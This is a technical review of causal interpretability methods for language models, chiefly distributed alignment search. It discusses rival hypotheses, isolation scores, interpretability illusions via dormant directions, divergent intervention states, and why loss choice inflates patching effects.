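Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (June 2026) made a more carefully matched comparison in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They asked language models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They argue that the models compare the numbers and the units separately, rather than converting both lengths to a common scale first.

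Their main high-level model has two variables, the difference between the logarithms of the numbers and the difference between the logarithms of the unit sizes. The left quantity is larger when the two differences add up to more than zero. They compared this with three other sets of variables and gave every set the same total of 1,024 dimensions:

| Variables | Number of variables | Dimensions for each |
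|---|---|---|
| Number difference and unit difference | 2 | 512 |
| Left and right quantities on a common scale | 2 | 512 |
| Number difference and the size of each unit | 3 | 341 |
| Each number and the size of each unit | 4 | 256 |

Each variable takes its value from a different source. Suppose the first source compares 300 cm with 2 m, and the second compares 5 m with 7 m. The main model takes the number difference from the first source, where 300 is far larger than 2, and the unit difference from the second, where the units are the same. It therefore predicts that the left quantity is larger. The common-scale model takes the left quantity from the first source (3 m) and the right quantity from the second (7 m), so it predicts that the right quantity is larger.

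The researchers trained on 20,000 examples and tested on 1,000 others, half of which should change the output. In Qwen3-4B-Base, at the last token of the second unit, the number and unit differences had the highest IIA at every layer reported. The other three sets were always lower, but above chance (0.5). The pattern held across total ranks from 256 to 2,048, three random seeds, and other models and unit systems.

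The comparison with the common-scale model is the fairest, because that model has the same number of variables and the same rank for each. This comparison is good evidence that the differences are easier to swap than the converted quantities.

Sasaki and colleagues also take the rivals' above-chance scores as a sign that the model represents those variables to some extent. That conclusion is less secure, because a subspace can score above 0.5 without representing them. Suppose the search finds a subspace that copies the first source's answer. The common-scale model compares the first source's left quantity with the second source's right quantity. If all the quantities are drawn independently from the same distribution, the copied answer will match that model's prediction two thirds of the time, which is the chance that the first source's left quantity is either larger than both right quantities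 or smaller than both.

A similar shortcut exists for the main model, and it also gives about two-thirds agreement if both differences are normally distributed with the same spread. Copying one source's answer helps less with four variables from four sources, where the agreement is about 58% if the four terms are normally distributed with the same spread. Some of the gap between the variable sets could therefore come from how well copying a single answer works for each set. Scoring this shortcut directly on the test pairs would give each set its own baseline.

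The study claims more broadly that models use rough cues instead of an exact comparison. DAS doesn't test this claim, because the main high-level model adds the two exact differences and always gets the right answer. The evidence for it comes from a separate regression that predicts the language model's preferences. For metric lengths that differ by less than a factor of about 1.6, the signs of the two differences explained 76% of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences, while their exact values explained 6%. A high-level model that used only the rough cues and made the same mistakes as the language model would connect the DAS experiment to the claim more directly.

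### Variables that the swap should leave alone

A subspace that encodes the intended variable can also encode others. *RAVEL*, a dataset by Huang and colleagues, tests for this with entities that have several attributes, such as cities, which have a country, a continent and a language. The high-level model stores these attributes as separate variables, so swapping one should leave the others unchanged.

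For example, if the base is Toronto, the source is Rome and the target attribute is country, the model should complete "Toronto is in the country of" with "Italy" after the swap. It should still output English as the language people speak in Toronto. The cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value. The isolation score is the share of tests on other attributes in which the base's value stays the same. Huang and colleagues average the two into a single score for how well a method separates the attributes.

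| Edit | Country of Toronto | Language of Toronto | Cause | Isolation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Canada | English | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The whole activation for the city | Italy | Italian | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A subspace that carries only the country | Italy | English | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These ideal outcomes for one pair show why the average is easier to interpret when both of its component scores are reported with it. Doing nothing and copying everything both score 0.5, the first because it leaves the country unchanged and the second because it also changes the language. An average of 0.7 could come from a subspace that changes the country reliably but often disturbs the language, or from one that seldom changes anything.

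Like the no-intervention floor, the isolation result depends on which bases and sources are paired. If the base is Toronto and the source is London, the swap should change the country from Canada to the United Kingdom, but both cities have English as their main language. The isolation test will pass even if the swap also copies the language. Only sources with a different main language can reveal this problem.

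Standard DAS trains on the target attribute alone, so its loss doesn't penalize a subspace that also encodes other attributes. Multi-task DAS adds a loss for each attribute that should stay the same. For example, if the target is country and the intervention swaps in Italy, training rewards the new answer "Italy" on questions about the country and the original answer "English" on questions about the language. Huang and colleagues found that multi-task DAS did best among the methods they compared on Llama-2-7B.

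The isolation score is a less independent check when DAS trains for isolation, just as IIA is when DAS trains on it. The held-out cities and sentence templates in *RAVEL* help only partly, because those tests still use attributes that DAS was trained to preserve. Researchers could also leave one attribute out of training, for example by training DAS to preserve a city's language but not its time zone, and then test whether the intervention leaves the time zone unchanged.

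A failure of isolation can also mean that the high-level model is wrong. A language model might infer a city's language from its country in its later layers. Changing the country to Italy should then change the language to Italian, even if the subspace encodes only the country. The high-level model has no arrow from country to language, so this correct inference would count as a failure. Repeating the swap at later layers could help distinguish this case from one where the subspace also encodes the language, because an inferred language should stop changing once the network has already computed it.

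### More than one algorithm can pass

A hypothesis can fit better than a few alternatives without being the only one that fits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

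There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One program checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks separately whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is. The two programs compute different intermediate variables but always give the same answer.

The researchers took two candidate algorithms for XOR and tried every way of matching their intermediate variables to groups of neurons in this network. They found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, after leaving out any that a broader mapping already covered. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so perfect IIA wasn't enough to identify which algorithm the network used or where.

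They then repeated the experiment with other logic gates and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. The search covered groups of neurons, not learned rotations. A rotation can also pick out any group of neurons, so allowing rotations would probably add candidates.

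Logic-gate tasks make ambiguity especially likely. Two yes-or-no inputs have only four combinations, so there are few distinct predictions to test, even with some noise added to the inputs. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of perfect mappings, at least up to four gates. Arithmetic and language tasks have far more inputs and often more possible answers, which should rule out many alternative mappings. Nobody knows how many remain in a large model, because the candidates are impossible to enumerate.

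Two hypotheses that pass the test can be compatible. A network may compute both sets of intermediate variables, or compute one set that determines the other. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not need a unique explanation. But perfect IIA isn't enough to support a claim to have found the algorithm a network uses, because it doesn't rule out other algorithms.

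### Testing the score where the truth is known

Nobody knows the correct high-level model of a trained language model, so it is hard to say how often a wrong one gets a high IIA. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, avoided this problem by using systems whose workings they knew. They compared more than 30 metrics on simulations that included logic circuits, a gas and a predator-prey population. They also built six small test cases in which an incorrect explanation is hard to tell from the correct one.

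The causal abstraction error (CAE) metric compares the intermediate variables as well as the output. It requires an explicit rule for translating the system's low-level state into the value of each high-level variable. The full version also disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, to check that they have no effect.

| What is wrong with the explanation | IIA | CAE without disturbing omitted parts | Full CAE |
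|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a variable that affects the output | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| It omits a backup route to the output | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Its intermediate variable has the wrong value | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| It claims an effect of the intermediate variable that doesn't exist | Catches | Catches | Catches |
| It is wrong about states that inputs never produce | Catches | Catches | Catches |
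| It denies a real effect of the intermediate variable | Misses | Catches | Catches |

In the case with the wrong intermediate value, the real system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. The incorrect explanation has m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3, so its second error cancels its first. Copying m from a source with x = 4 gives m = 8 and z = 11 in the real system, while the incorrect explanation predicts m = 12 and z = 11. IIA compares only z, so the incorrect explanation gets a perfect score. CAE also compares m, which is 8 in the real system and 12 in the explanation.

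This error is not very serious for DAS. A learned subspace has no built-in units, so 2x and 3x are the same variable on different scales. They differ only once the researcher has specified how to read a number from the activations. The example still shows that IIA cannot detect errors in an intermediate variable whenever later steps cancel them out.

Two other rows are harder to reconcile with how IIA works in DAS experiments. The benchmark reports that IIA catches an error about states that no input can reach, but an interchange intervention copies values from real source runs, so it should never produce such a state. The benchmark also reports that IIA misses an explanation that wrongly gives m no effect. IIA should detect this error, because copying m between two runs would change the real system's output but not the explanation's predicted output. The benchmark may choose its interventions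 differently, for example by sampling all possible values of a variable and skipping variables that have no effect on the output in the explanation. Its IIA scores therefore may not carry over exactly to a typical DAS paper.

The two errors of omission suggest a useful control for DAS, in which the researcher keeps the learned subspace from the base and copies everything else at the site from the source. If the site carries the variable only in the subspace, the output should no longer follow the source's value of that variable. If the output does follow it, the network has another copy that the swap missed. Both parts come from natural activations, but their combination may be unusual.

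The benchmark also shows why a large test set may contain little evidence about a particular rival hypothesis. Méloux and colleagues built transformers that rank the items in a list and compared them with a ranking program that makes an error only when the first item is the smallest. The number of interventions needed to detect the error grew in proportion to the length of the list, because the first item is less often the smallest in a longer list. If two hypotheses disagree on 1% of randomly chosen pairs, a researcher needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of including at least one on which they disagree. Generating pairs on which the hypotheses disagree is much more efficient.

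Even with a better metric, researchers would need to test rival variables. If BERT's subspace stores two words and later layers compute whether one entails the other, a rule that maps each pair of words to yes or no can still be a valid abstraction. The entailment variable would pass CAE under that rule, because every pair with the same relation would have the same effect on the answer. Showing that the network still stores the words requires testing the finer hypothesis with pairs that distinguish the words from the relation.

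## Subspaces that act through dormant directions and unnatural states

A learned subspace can generalize to unseen pairs, have a low rank and outperform rival variables, yet still change the output through a dormant pathway of the kind Makelov and colleagues described. DAS can find such a subspace by combining a direction along which the base and source activations differ with an unrelated direction that affects later layers.

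### A worked example in two dimensions

Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example of a site with two neurons. Going from the base to the source changes the activation by (1, 0), so only the first neuron differs. The gradient of the output is (0, 1), so the output depends only on the second neuron. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like the first neuron causally disconnected, because changing it doesn't affect the output. They call a direction like the second neuron dormant, because changing it could affect the output but it has almost the same value in both runs.

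| What the swap copies | Change in the activation | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The first neuron | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second neuron | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal (1, 1)/√2 | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 |
| The other diagonal (1, −1)/√2 | (1/2, −1/2) | −1/2 |

The difference between the two runs has a length of 1/√2 along the first diagonal, so the swap adds (1/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (1/2, 1/2). This gives the second neuron a value it has in neither run. Copying the whole state has no effect because the other diagonal moves the second neuron back by the same amount. This is one case of a general theorem about when part of the activation has a larger effect than the whole.

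For a direction at an angle α to the first neuron, the effect of patching is cos α · sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search that maximises the effect therefore favours an equal mixture of the two neurons. The effect also grows with the output's sensitivity to the second neuron. If that sensitivity were ten times as large, patching along the 45-degree direction would have an effect of 5, while patching the whole state would still have none.

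### The name-position experiment

Makelov and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT-2 Small, using indirect object identification, the name-completion task that Sutter and colleagues later ran on Pythia. The variable is again the order of the two names.

Wang and colleagues had traced how GPT-2 does this task. Attention heads move information between tokens. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position signal to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and heads in later layers use the signal to pick the name. The layer 8 MLP, which processes each token separately, contributes very little.

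This made the MLP a good place to look for a misleading result. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction on its hidden neurons and another on the residual stream after layer 8. They split each direction into a read part, which affects the output of the next weights, and an ignored part, which those weights map to zero. They then swapped activations along each part alone. If the network uses the learned direction, removing the ignored part should make little difference.

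The split is exact for the MLP. Its output matrix maps 3,072 hidden neurons to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on the output. In the residual stream, every direction matters to at least one later component, so the researchers counted a direction as read if it affected where three of the name-picking heads attended. This left 192 read dimensions.

They measured success by the logit difference, the log odds of the correct name over the other name. A decrease of 100% makes the two names equally likely on average, and a larger decrease makes the other name more likely. The table also gives the share of swaps after which the model predicted the other name, which is the correct output under the high-level model.

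| Edit | MLP, decrease in logit difference | MLP, answers switched | Residual stream, decrease in logit difference | Residual stream, answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Read part alone | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Ignored part alone | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the MLP, the learned direction removes almost half of the logit difference, but its two parts do far less when swapped separately. Copying the whole activation slightly favours the correct name. The two parts have lengths of about 0.75 and 0.65, close to the equal mixture expected from the two-dimensional case. These results are strong evidence that most of the effect occurs because differences in the ignored part change the activation along the read part.

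The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect when the ignored part is removed. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the later heads' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. The researchers computed that second direction from the heads' attention scores, without DAS, so the agreement is independent support.

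In the most telling control, the researchers trained DAS on the hidden neurons of a random MLP and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference more than the direction in the real MLP did. DAS can therefore find a direction with this effect even if the MLP has learned nothing about name position, as long as the MLP sits between the heads that write the signal and the heads that use it.

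Makelov and colleagues expect the same to happen in most MLPs in such a position. The incoming signal makes some combination of hidden neurons differ between the two kinds of sentence, and much of that difference can fall in the ignored dimensions. The output matrix can also produce almost any change in the residual stream, including the one that later heads respond to.

### Factual recall

The second experiment used GPT-2 XL and pairs of facts. For each pair, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction along which copying activations from one prompt would change the model's completion of the other. For example, copying from "The Colosseum is in" should make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The directions often succeeded in the MLPs, but the effect disappeared when the researchers swapped only the read part. Copying the entire MLP activation had a negligible effect.

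They also connected this result to ROME, a method that changes a stored fact with a small edit to an MLP's output matrix. Earlier work had found that ROME can succeed in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits with changes along a single direction of the activations, and the two had similar effects in layers 20 to 35.

They scored these edits by how much the probability of the new answer rose, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. Without the ignored part, every score was below 0.001. ROME may therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to change the model's answer, but it means a successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the fact.

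### Why unseen pairs and rank sweeps miss the problem

The 46.7% result comes from unseen pairs, with new names, objects and places, and a template that the search never used. Testing on them didn't expose the problem because the mixture doesn't depend on particular sentences. The ignored part differs with name position in the new sentences too, and the output matrix is the same for every input.

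Increasing the rank doesn't remove the mixture either. A larger subspace can contain the misleading direction along with others that hardly vary between base and source, so swapping those changes almost nothing. With 100 dimensions in the MLP, the decrease in logit difference rose from 46.7% to 62%, and the share of switched answers rose from 4.2% to 13%. A researcher could easily mistake this for a real variable spread over several dimensions. The effect vanishes only at full rank, and many sweeps stop long before that.

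### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They argue that there is no reason to expect the directions along which inputs make activations vary to match the directions that have an effect through later weights. A variable spread over many neurons will usually have a part that has no effect through those weights. On this view, it is normal for that part to be large in a distributed code, and its size is not evidence that the explanation is false.

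Their main counterexample is a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had used. It copies its input x to three hidden neurons as (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries the signal. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping along the sum of the first two neurons gives (3, 2, 1), which also produces 5. Whole-state patching gives 5 as well, so comparing the mixed direction with the whole state would not distinguish it from the third neuron.

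Wu and colleagues show that the third neuron, the supposedly faithful direction, fails the proposed check, because its read part keeps only 20% of the effect. This depends on leaving the read part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, which Wu and colleagues say would make the failure worse. Working through the toy network gives a different result:

| Direction | Effect of full swap | Read part, not rescaled | Read part, rescaled to length 1 |
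|---|---|---|---|
| Third neuron | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Sum of first and second neurons | 100% | 40% | 100% |

The output responds to only one direction, (0, 2, 1), so the read parts of the third neuron and the mixed direction are the same after rescaling. Swapping along that direction transfers everything that affects the output. The third neuron therefore passes the check as Makelov and colleagues ran it, but so does the mixed direction. The example still supports a weaker objection, that the check can't define which directions are faithful. The check can distinguish more directions in GPT-2's MLP, whose output matrix responds to 768 dimensions.

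Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. They regard a 4.2% success rate as a failure to find any relevant structure, and point out that the logit difference can fall by half without changing any answers. For example, if the model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and the edit lowers this to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, although the probability barely changes.

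That is a fair warning about the metric, but GPT-2 starts from a much larger average difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A 46.7% decrease would lower the odds to roughly 6.5 to 1. GPT-2 would still favor the same answer, but the shift is substantial for one component.

Wu and colleagues' own results also show a limit of IIA, since a low score for one component can simply mean that several components have to act together. Their replication gave an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, but 0% in every individual attention head in layer 8, including the two that Wang and colleagues had identified as carrying the signal.

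Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on that same pair, so overfitting is very likely. The high-level model was also trivial, since it only had to return the source's answer. These directions show that a dormant pathway can produce a chosen answer, but not that DAS would find the same pathway when trained on many facts and tested on others.

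### What would settle the disagreement

The two groups agree on more than the title of the reply suggests. Both find that name position is easy to swap in the residual stream after layer 8, and neither thinks the MLP makes an important contribution. Wu and colleagues agree that directions like the one in the MLP will be common. Makelov and colleagues still consider DAS useful, and recommend running it on the residual stream and checking its results by other means.

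They disagree about whether the edit creates a new signal in the MLP or changes only one of two existing signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes the misleading direction look like the faithful one. But they reply that doing this in a real model would mean mixing activations from different components, which seem to have different functions. They also think it unlikely that strong signals would cancel almost exactly in so many MLPs.

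We can't decide between these descriptions by running more swaps on the same sentences. In the two-dimensional example, the diagonals have effects of 1/2 and −1/2 whether or not we call them cancelling signals. It would be better to find unedited inputs on which the read part takes the values that the edit gives it. If the output on those inputs changed as the hypothesis predicts, and resetting the read part removed the change, the pathway would be part of the network's ordinary computation.

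Makelov and colleagues did part of this. On unedited sentences, the read part separates the two name orders much less clearly than the ignored part. The edit makes the MLP's output differ strongly between the two orders, in the opposite direction from before. Wu and colleagues respond that such differences in activations are weak causal evidence by themselves, which is why the second step, resetting the read part, matters. The measurements cover only one family of sentences, so they don't show whether the pathway is active on other text. The random MLP is harder to reconcile with the idea of learned signals that cancel.

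### Measuring how unnatural an edited state is

An edit can create an unnatural state without using a dormant direction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Grant and colleagues, begins with a geometric example. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc even though each coordinate has a natural value. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the swapped coordinates avoid this problem.

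Grant and colleagues use the earth mover's distance to measure the divergence in real models. It pairs edited activations with natural ones so that the average distance between pairs is as small as possible. The baseline is the same distance between two sets of natural activations. All three kinds of edit they tested, including Boundless DAS on the Alpaca price task, exceeded this baseline.

The distance between whole sets can be small even when a few edits are extreme, so the paper also scores individual activations. For example, it measures how far each one lies from a flat surface fitted to its natural neighbours, or how densely natural activations occur around it.

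### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless for many purposes if it has no effect on the output from any of the natural activations under study. Whether it is harmless depends on what the researcher wants to claim, because a change that does not affect the final answer can still alter an intermediate layer, which would matter for a claim about that layer.

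Harmful divergence can activate a hidden pathway. One example replaces DAS with a simpler edit that adds the difference between the average activations of two classes. Class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One neuron in the next layer adds the first two coordinates, subtracts the last two and outputs zero if the result is negative. Its output is zero for all four activations.

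The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the silent neuron now outputs 0.5. The other two neurons in that layer output zero, so the switch to class A depends entirely on a neuron that no natural activation turns on. The intervention produces the intended output but shows nothing about how the network normally recognises class A.

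An edit can also have a side effect that appears only in some contexts. In an extension of the same network, the edited state gives class A when an added context value is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, it gives a third class, which the unedited network never chooses in that range. A test set without those context values would miss this, and a language model has too many possible contexts to test them all. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence that can affect the output and testing edits in varied contexts.

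### Training edits to stay closer to natural states

Grant and colleagues also try to reduce divergence during training. For each swap, they collect natural activations that already have the variable values the edit should produce, and average them to get a target, h_CL. Their counterfactual latent loss compares the edited activation ĥ with this target:

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The full training objective is the usual DAS loss plus this loss multiplied by an adjustable weight. On the Alpaca task, small weights reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA.

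They then trained an alignment on a version of this loss alone, restricted to the subspaces for the hypothesised variables. They tested it on a small artificial network with ten classes arranged along two known directions. The distance along those directions was 0.032 with ordinary DAS and 0.007 with the new loss, while IIA was 0.997 and 0.9988 respectively. IIA alone would have given almost no sign of the difference in divergence.

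The difference showed up when the researchers fitted an alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another with different spacing. The new loss gave higher IIA, and alignments with more divergence in training tended to do worse on the other group. Testing on a shifted distribution can therefore expose some of these problems, although the evidence comes from a very simple network.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that an edit can stay close to its target without using the network's normal pathway. The target itself may not be a natural state. In their hidden-pathway example, the average of the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three neurons in the next layer output zero for this average, so the network doesn't classify it as A. Averaging only over very similar activations would reduce this risk, but suitable examples can be scarce. The original Alpaca data contained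 few examples with the required combinations of values, so the researchers had to generate more.

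## Comparing the learned subspace with patching the whole state

Copying a whole activation transfers everything that the source run computed at that site, yet copying only the part that DAS learns often changes the output more. In *CausalGym*, Arora and colleagues scored DAS and six alternatives by how far each shifted the odds towards the source's word. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published DAS scores by those of whole-state patching and found a median ratio between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size.

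In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) reported a similar result for film reviews. On their scale, 0% is the unedited output and 100% is the output for a review of the opposite sentiment. Swapping one learned direction in Pythia-1.4b scored 109.8%.

Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that most of this excess over whole-state patching comes from the loss used to train DAS, rather than from DAS isolating the variable more cleanly than the whole activation does. They use whole-state patching as the reference because it involves no training.

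### What whole-state patching measures

The total effect, T, is how much the output changes when the source input replaces the base input entirely. Tanyel and Ayvaz measure the output by the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. Suppose the base is a positive film review, the source is a negative one, and the model must complete "This movie is". If the log odds of "terrible" over "great" are −3 for the base and 2 for the source, T is 5.

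Copying the activations at every position of one layer reproduces T exactly. The later layers then receive the same activations as in the source run, and everything else they use, such as the weights, is the same in both runs, so they produce the same output. This requires the two inputs to have the same length, with their tokens lined up. Copying the last state, which is the final layer's output at the last token, also reproduces T exactly, because only the final normalisation and the output weights come after it.

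Copying one position in an earlier layer may not give T, because later layers also read the other positions, which still hold values from the base run. In the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", both "sweet" and "cherished" carry the sentiment. Copying the state at either word in layer 2 of Qwen2.5-0.5B moves the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer.

Mixing base and source activations can also produce an effect larger than T. In Pythia-410m, copying the activations of both words gave 120% of T at layer 14 and 122% at layer 15. When the set of positions is incomplete, the subspace's effect should therefore be compared with G, the measured effect of patching the whole state at those positions, rather than with T.

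### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation at a site, and let w be the gradient of the log odds with respect to the activation, evaluated midway between the two activations. To a linear approximation, adding a vector v to the base activation changes the log odds by w·v.

Swapping along a direction d of length 1 adds (d·Δ)d, so its effect is (w·d)(d·Δ). Averaged over pairs, this can be written with a single symmetric matrix:

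M = average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ)

effect of swapping along d = dᵀMd

effect of copying the whole state = average of w·Δ = tr M

The trace, tr M, is the sum of the diagonal entries of M, and it is the same for any choice of perpendicular axes. The effect of d and the total effect of the directions perpendicular to it therefore add up to the effect of the whole state. Patching some of the directions has a larger effect than patching the whole state exactly when the remaining directions have a negative total effect.

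Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with a difference of Δ = (1, 0) and a gradient of w = (1, 1). The matrix M then has the rows (1, ½) and (½, 0). Its eigenvalues, 1.207 and −0.207, are the largest and smallest effects that any single direction can have.

| What the swap copies | Change in the activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction of the difference, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
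| The direction of the gradient, (1, 1)/√2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between them | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The direction perpendicular to the halfway one | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The halfway direction has the largest effect because it moves the second coordinate, which is the same in both runs, by 0.354. The perpendicular direction moves it back. The first coordinate carries the entire difference between the inputs, so the larger effect doesn't mean that the halfway direction represents the variable better. With a gradient of (0, 1), the same calculation gives the earlier dormant-direction example.

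For a single pair with an angle θ below 90 degrees between the difference and the gradient, patching one direction can have at most ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of patching the whole state. This maximum is 1.5 times at 60 degrees and about 3.4 times at 80 degrees. Patching some direction always has a larger effect than patching the whole state unless the difference and the gradient point the same way.

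The average effect over many pairs can behave differently from the effect on a single pair. If one pair has w = Δ = (1, 0) and another has w = Δ = (0, 1), copying the whole state has an average effect of 1, but no single direction can have an average effect of more than ½.

For a subspace of rank k whose directions are the columns of P, the effect is tr(PᵀMP), and its maximum is the sum of the k largest eigenvalues of M. If every pair has the same gradient direction, M has at most one positive eigenvalue, so a higher rank can't increase the maximum. A higher rank also doesn't remove the excess over patching the whole state, because the search can fill the extra dimensions with directions that have no effect. The subspace has to include the directions that have a negative effect only at full rank.

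When pairs have different answers, M can have several positive eigenvalues and the maximum can grow with rank. In a name-completion task with twenty names, DAS reached only about a fifth of T at rank 1 but exceeded T at rank 16 in every model tested, so testing only rank 1 would have missed the excess.

### How the loss selects the direction

Geiger and colleagues trained DAS with cross-entropy. *MIB* (2025) describes the same loss for its benchmark but trains only the k directions it needs instead of a complete rotation. DAS can keep lowering this loss after it has matched the source run. Suppose there are only two answers, and the unedited network gives the right one log odds of 2 on the source input, which is a probability of 88%. If DAS raises the log odds to 4, the probability rises to 98% and the loss falls from 0.13 to 0.02.

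Tigges and colleagues instead trained on the difference between the two answers' scores. That loss doesn't level off, so it rewards a larger effect without limit.

To test how much the loss matters, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions at the last state on 90 tasks and fourteen models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Not every task worked in every model, which left 1,168 model-task combinations. For each combination, they started from the same three random directions and changed only the loss. One alternative loss was the squared difference between the edit's effect and T on each pair, which penalises an overshoot as much as a shortfall.

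| Tasks | Combinations | Cross-entropy, median effect | Squared error, median distance from T |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CausalGym* | 404 | 2.79 T | 2.4% |
| Further grammatical constructions | 210 | 1.61 T | 4.0% |
| Sentiment templates | 118 | 3.35 T | 8.4% |
| RAVEL attributes | 270 | 2.35 T | 3.7% |
| Name completion, two names | 13 | 1.80 T | 0.5% |
| Name completion, twenty names | 13 | 0.16 T | 83.1% |
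| All tasks, including some not listed | 1,168 | 2.34 T | 3.0% |

In 1,096 of the 1,124 combinations where at least one direction reliably exceeded T, the direction trained with cross-entropy did so. The median effect with cross-entropy was 1.34 T above the reference, while the effect with squared error was typically within 0.03 T of it. Switching to squared error therefore removed almost all of the typical excess, though these medians describe different quantities and don't give an exact share.

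As expected, a direction trained with squared error to match T has an effect close to T. The useful finding is that a swap along one direction can reproduce the network's own effect, so neither the network nor the swap forces the effect to exceed T. This doesn't show that the trained direction is the one that carries the variable, since many directions can have an effect of exactly T.

The theory also made testable predictions. In tasks with two possible answers, it used the angle between the average difference and the gradient to predict the largest effect before any training, with a median error of 2% to 6% in each model. The median angle was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 T. These figures exclude Gemma-2-9B, whose final scores pass through a function that flattens large values. In that model, the largest effect exceeded the first-order prediction in 47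 of 71 tasks, but in none after the researchers removed the function.

Nearly all the cases where cross-entropy failed to exceed T involved words such as "ever", which normally need a negative word earlier in the sentence. The models gave "ever" a probability of less than 1%, and making an already unlikely word less likely barely lowers the cross-entropy loss. Training therefore did little to steer DAS toward a direction that mainly suppressed "ever", though such a direction would have moved the log odds further. This is good evidence that the details of the loss affect the size of the effect.

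Testing on unseen pairs doesn't solve the problem when the excess works the same way for every input. On new sentence templates for the two-name task, cross-entropy DAS still exceeded T in all 13 models tested. When the researchers trained DAS on film reviews and tested it on another sentiment template, its median effect fell to 0.83 T. Most of the excess disappeared, along with much of the direction's useful effect.

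### Inside the network

The same comparison is harder at earlier sites, because G has to be measured at each one. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this at 18,221 sites in the six smallest models. Each site was the last token of a word or phrase at one layer. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the sites (about 90%), with a median excess of 0.14 T at those sites.

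The ratio can therefore be large because patching the whole state has little effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the verb's whole activation at layer 10 moved the film-review answer by only 0.09 T, while the DAS direction moved it by 0.86 T. The DAS result alone would suggest that most of the sentiment passes through the verb at that layer.

Squared error with T as the target no longer removes the excess here, because a site may contribute only a small part of T. It works much better with the site's own G as the target. For each type of direction, Tanyel and Ayvaz fitted a straight line to the effects across all sites. The table uses those lines to compare the directions at a site where G is 0.2 T.

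| Direction | Fitted line | Effect when G is 0.2 T |
|---|---|---|
| DAS with cross-entropy | 1.46 G + 0.22 T | 0.51 T |
| DAS with squared error aimed at T | 0.80 G + 0.21 T | 0.37 T |
| DAS with squared error aimed at G | 0.91 G | 0.18 T |
| Difference between class averages, no training | 0.88 G | 0.18 T |

By this calculation, aiming at T removes a little under half of the excess, and aiming at G removes all of it. Aiming at T helps less when judged by the medians over all sites, which exceeded G by 0.11 T with cross-entropy and by 0.09 T with squared error aimed at T.

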